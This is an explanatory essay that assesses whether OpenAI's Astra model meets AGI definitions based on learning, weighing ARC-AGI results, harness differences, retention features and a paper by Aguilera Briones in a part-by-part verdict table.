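Performance on chosen tasks is the easiest standard to meet, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks after seeing the scores. OpenAI's own table shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 65.7 to Astra's 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. If broad test performance makes Astra an AGI, the case for Fable 5.1 is at least as strong.

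The AutomationBench score also doesn't show whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra failed more than half of the tasks, but the launch page gives no human score for comparison. Anyone judging the claim would need to know how well human workers do on the same tasks and how much supervision Astra requires.

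Astra's results affect the last row most. Aguilera Briones rejected the claim under this family partly because the best 2025 competition entry had solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra's 95.0% isn't directly comparable, because the competition entry was a small, cheap system and OpenAI measured Astra's score itself. But the leading models no longer do badly on these puzzles, so a judge can't reject a claim about them on that ground.

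This makes the paper's criticism of the family more important. A definition based on one class of abstract puzzle may measure skill at those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Its defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them has a real weakness. This is a good answer when a system fails, but a system that succeeds may still have other weaknesses.

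Aguilera Briones adds that scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests aren't comparable, because the second is harder. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Many people would probably fail such tests, so the tests would need a careful comparison with human performance to fit ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

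One limit of the paper is that Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and judged them alone, and nobody has yet checked whether other judges would reach the same verdicts. Aguilera Briones also doesn't say which family of definitions is right. Someone who thinks long-term memory is too much to require may have a good argument for a different definition, but that argument isn't evidence about a system.

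An AGI declaration has also had legal consequences. According to Aguilera Briones, public accounts indicate that OpenAI could at first decide for itself whether it had reached AGI under its agreement with Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they removed the link between the remaining payments and technological milestones. Brockman's remark in September therefore probably affected the partnership less than it would have a year earlier.

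### Astra part by part

A judge can mark each part of a learning requirement "met", "not met" or "not tested". The first two verdicts require a relevant result. "Not tested" here means that neither OpenAI's launch tables nor ARC Prize's report contains one, though somebody else may have run a test.

| Part | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from explanation | No relevant score | Not tested |
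| Learning from demonstration | 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 | Met for grid puzzles |
| Learning from exploration | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context features | Met for games with fixed rules |
| Learning from exploration with only its own notes | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not met by ARC Prize's standard |
| Retention in a new session | A note-keeping feature, but no score | Not tested |
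| Comparison with people | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Met for exploring these games, not tested for explanation or retention |

OpenAI's launch tables include neither CL-bench nor a test of learning a language from a grammar book. The closest test they include is MRCR, which measures whether a model can find the right item among several similar ones in a very long text. With eight such items and up to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may therefore be less likely than older models to miss a rule in a long manual. But many of the failures on CL-bench occurred when models had to apply a rule to a new case, which MRCR does not test.

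OpenAI also claims that Astra follows customers' templates closely and adapts when their requirements change. Both abilities would help a model learn from a teacher. But the examples on the launch page don't show how well Astra would have done without the template or the new instruction, so readers can't tell how much it learned from either.

The evidence on learning from demonstration is much better, but it doesn't set Astra far apart from other models. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 90.0%. All of them may have been trained on similar puzzles. Astra has clearly passed the usual version of the test, in which a model works out the rule from a few examples and completes a new grid. Finding out whether it can also explain the rule, correct mistakes or work backwards would require a test like the one Beger and colleagues gave to older models.

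According to Live Science, independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This objection to the ARC-AGI-3 result is weaker than it sounds, because ARC Prize ran the test and OpenAI's settings didn't tell the model how the games work. Live Science also notes that rival developers can't use the harness behind the 99.9% score, but that doesn't mean Astra failed to learn the games.

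ARC Prize also watched Astra play in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find a route. It then added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and compared its predictions with what happened. This is good evidence that Astra was learning how the game worked, because it kept extending its model to cover what it found. But the human players had no such tools, so these runs can't show whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person.

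The "not met" verdict depends on accepting ARC Prize's view that an AGI should manage with the Standard harness. Someone judging the product that customers use would not mark any part of the table "not met", but still could not count two of the parts as met.

OpenAI has released a retention feature in Codex that deals with the problem Patel had with Claude Code, whose summaries lost the reasons for earlier decisions. Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

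This should help Astra stay consistent during a long project, but OpenAI hasn't given a score for how much. The feature also doesn't show whether Astra retains what a user taught it when the user opens a new conversation. Continual Learning Bench could provide some evidence, but its leaderboard still had no result for Astra in October.

The comparison with humans is strong for the games because ARC Prize didn't select its players for skill at puzzles. But ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and the result doesn't show that Astra can learn a job, a language or a set of office rules as efficiently as a person.

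### Newer models

Results for newer models fill few of these gaps. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The later GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but that adds almost nothing to the evidence for learning from exploration.

Scores on HANDBOOK.md, which tests whether a model can follow a long company handbook, are more informative about learning from explanation. Even the three models that tied for first place in late November failed nearly half of the tasks. That is too many failures to judge the criterion met, but judging it not met would require a comparison with new employees who had read the same handbook.
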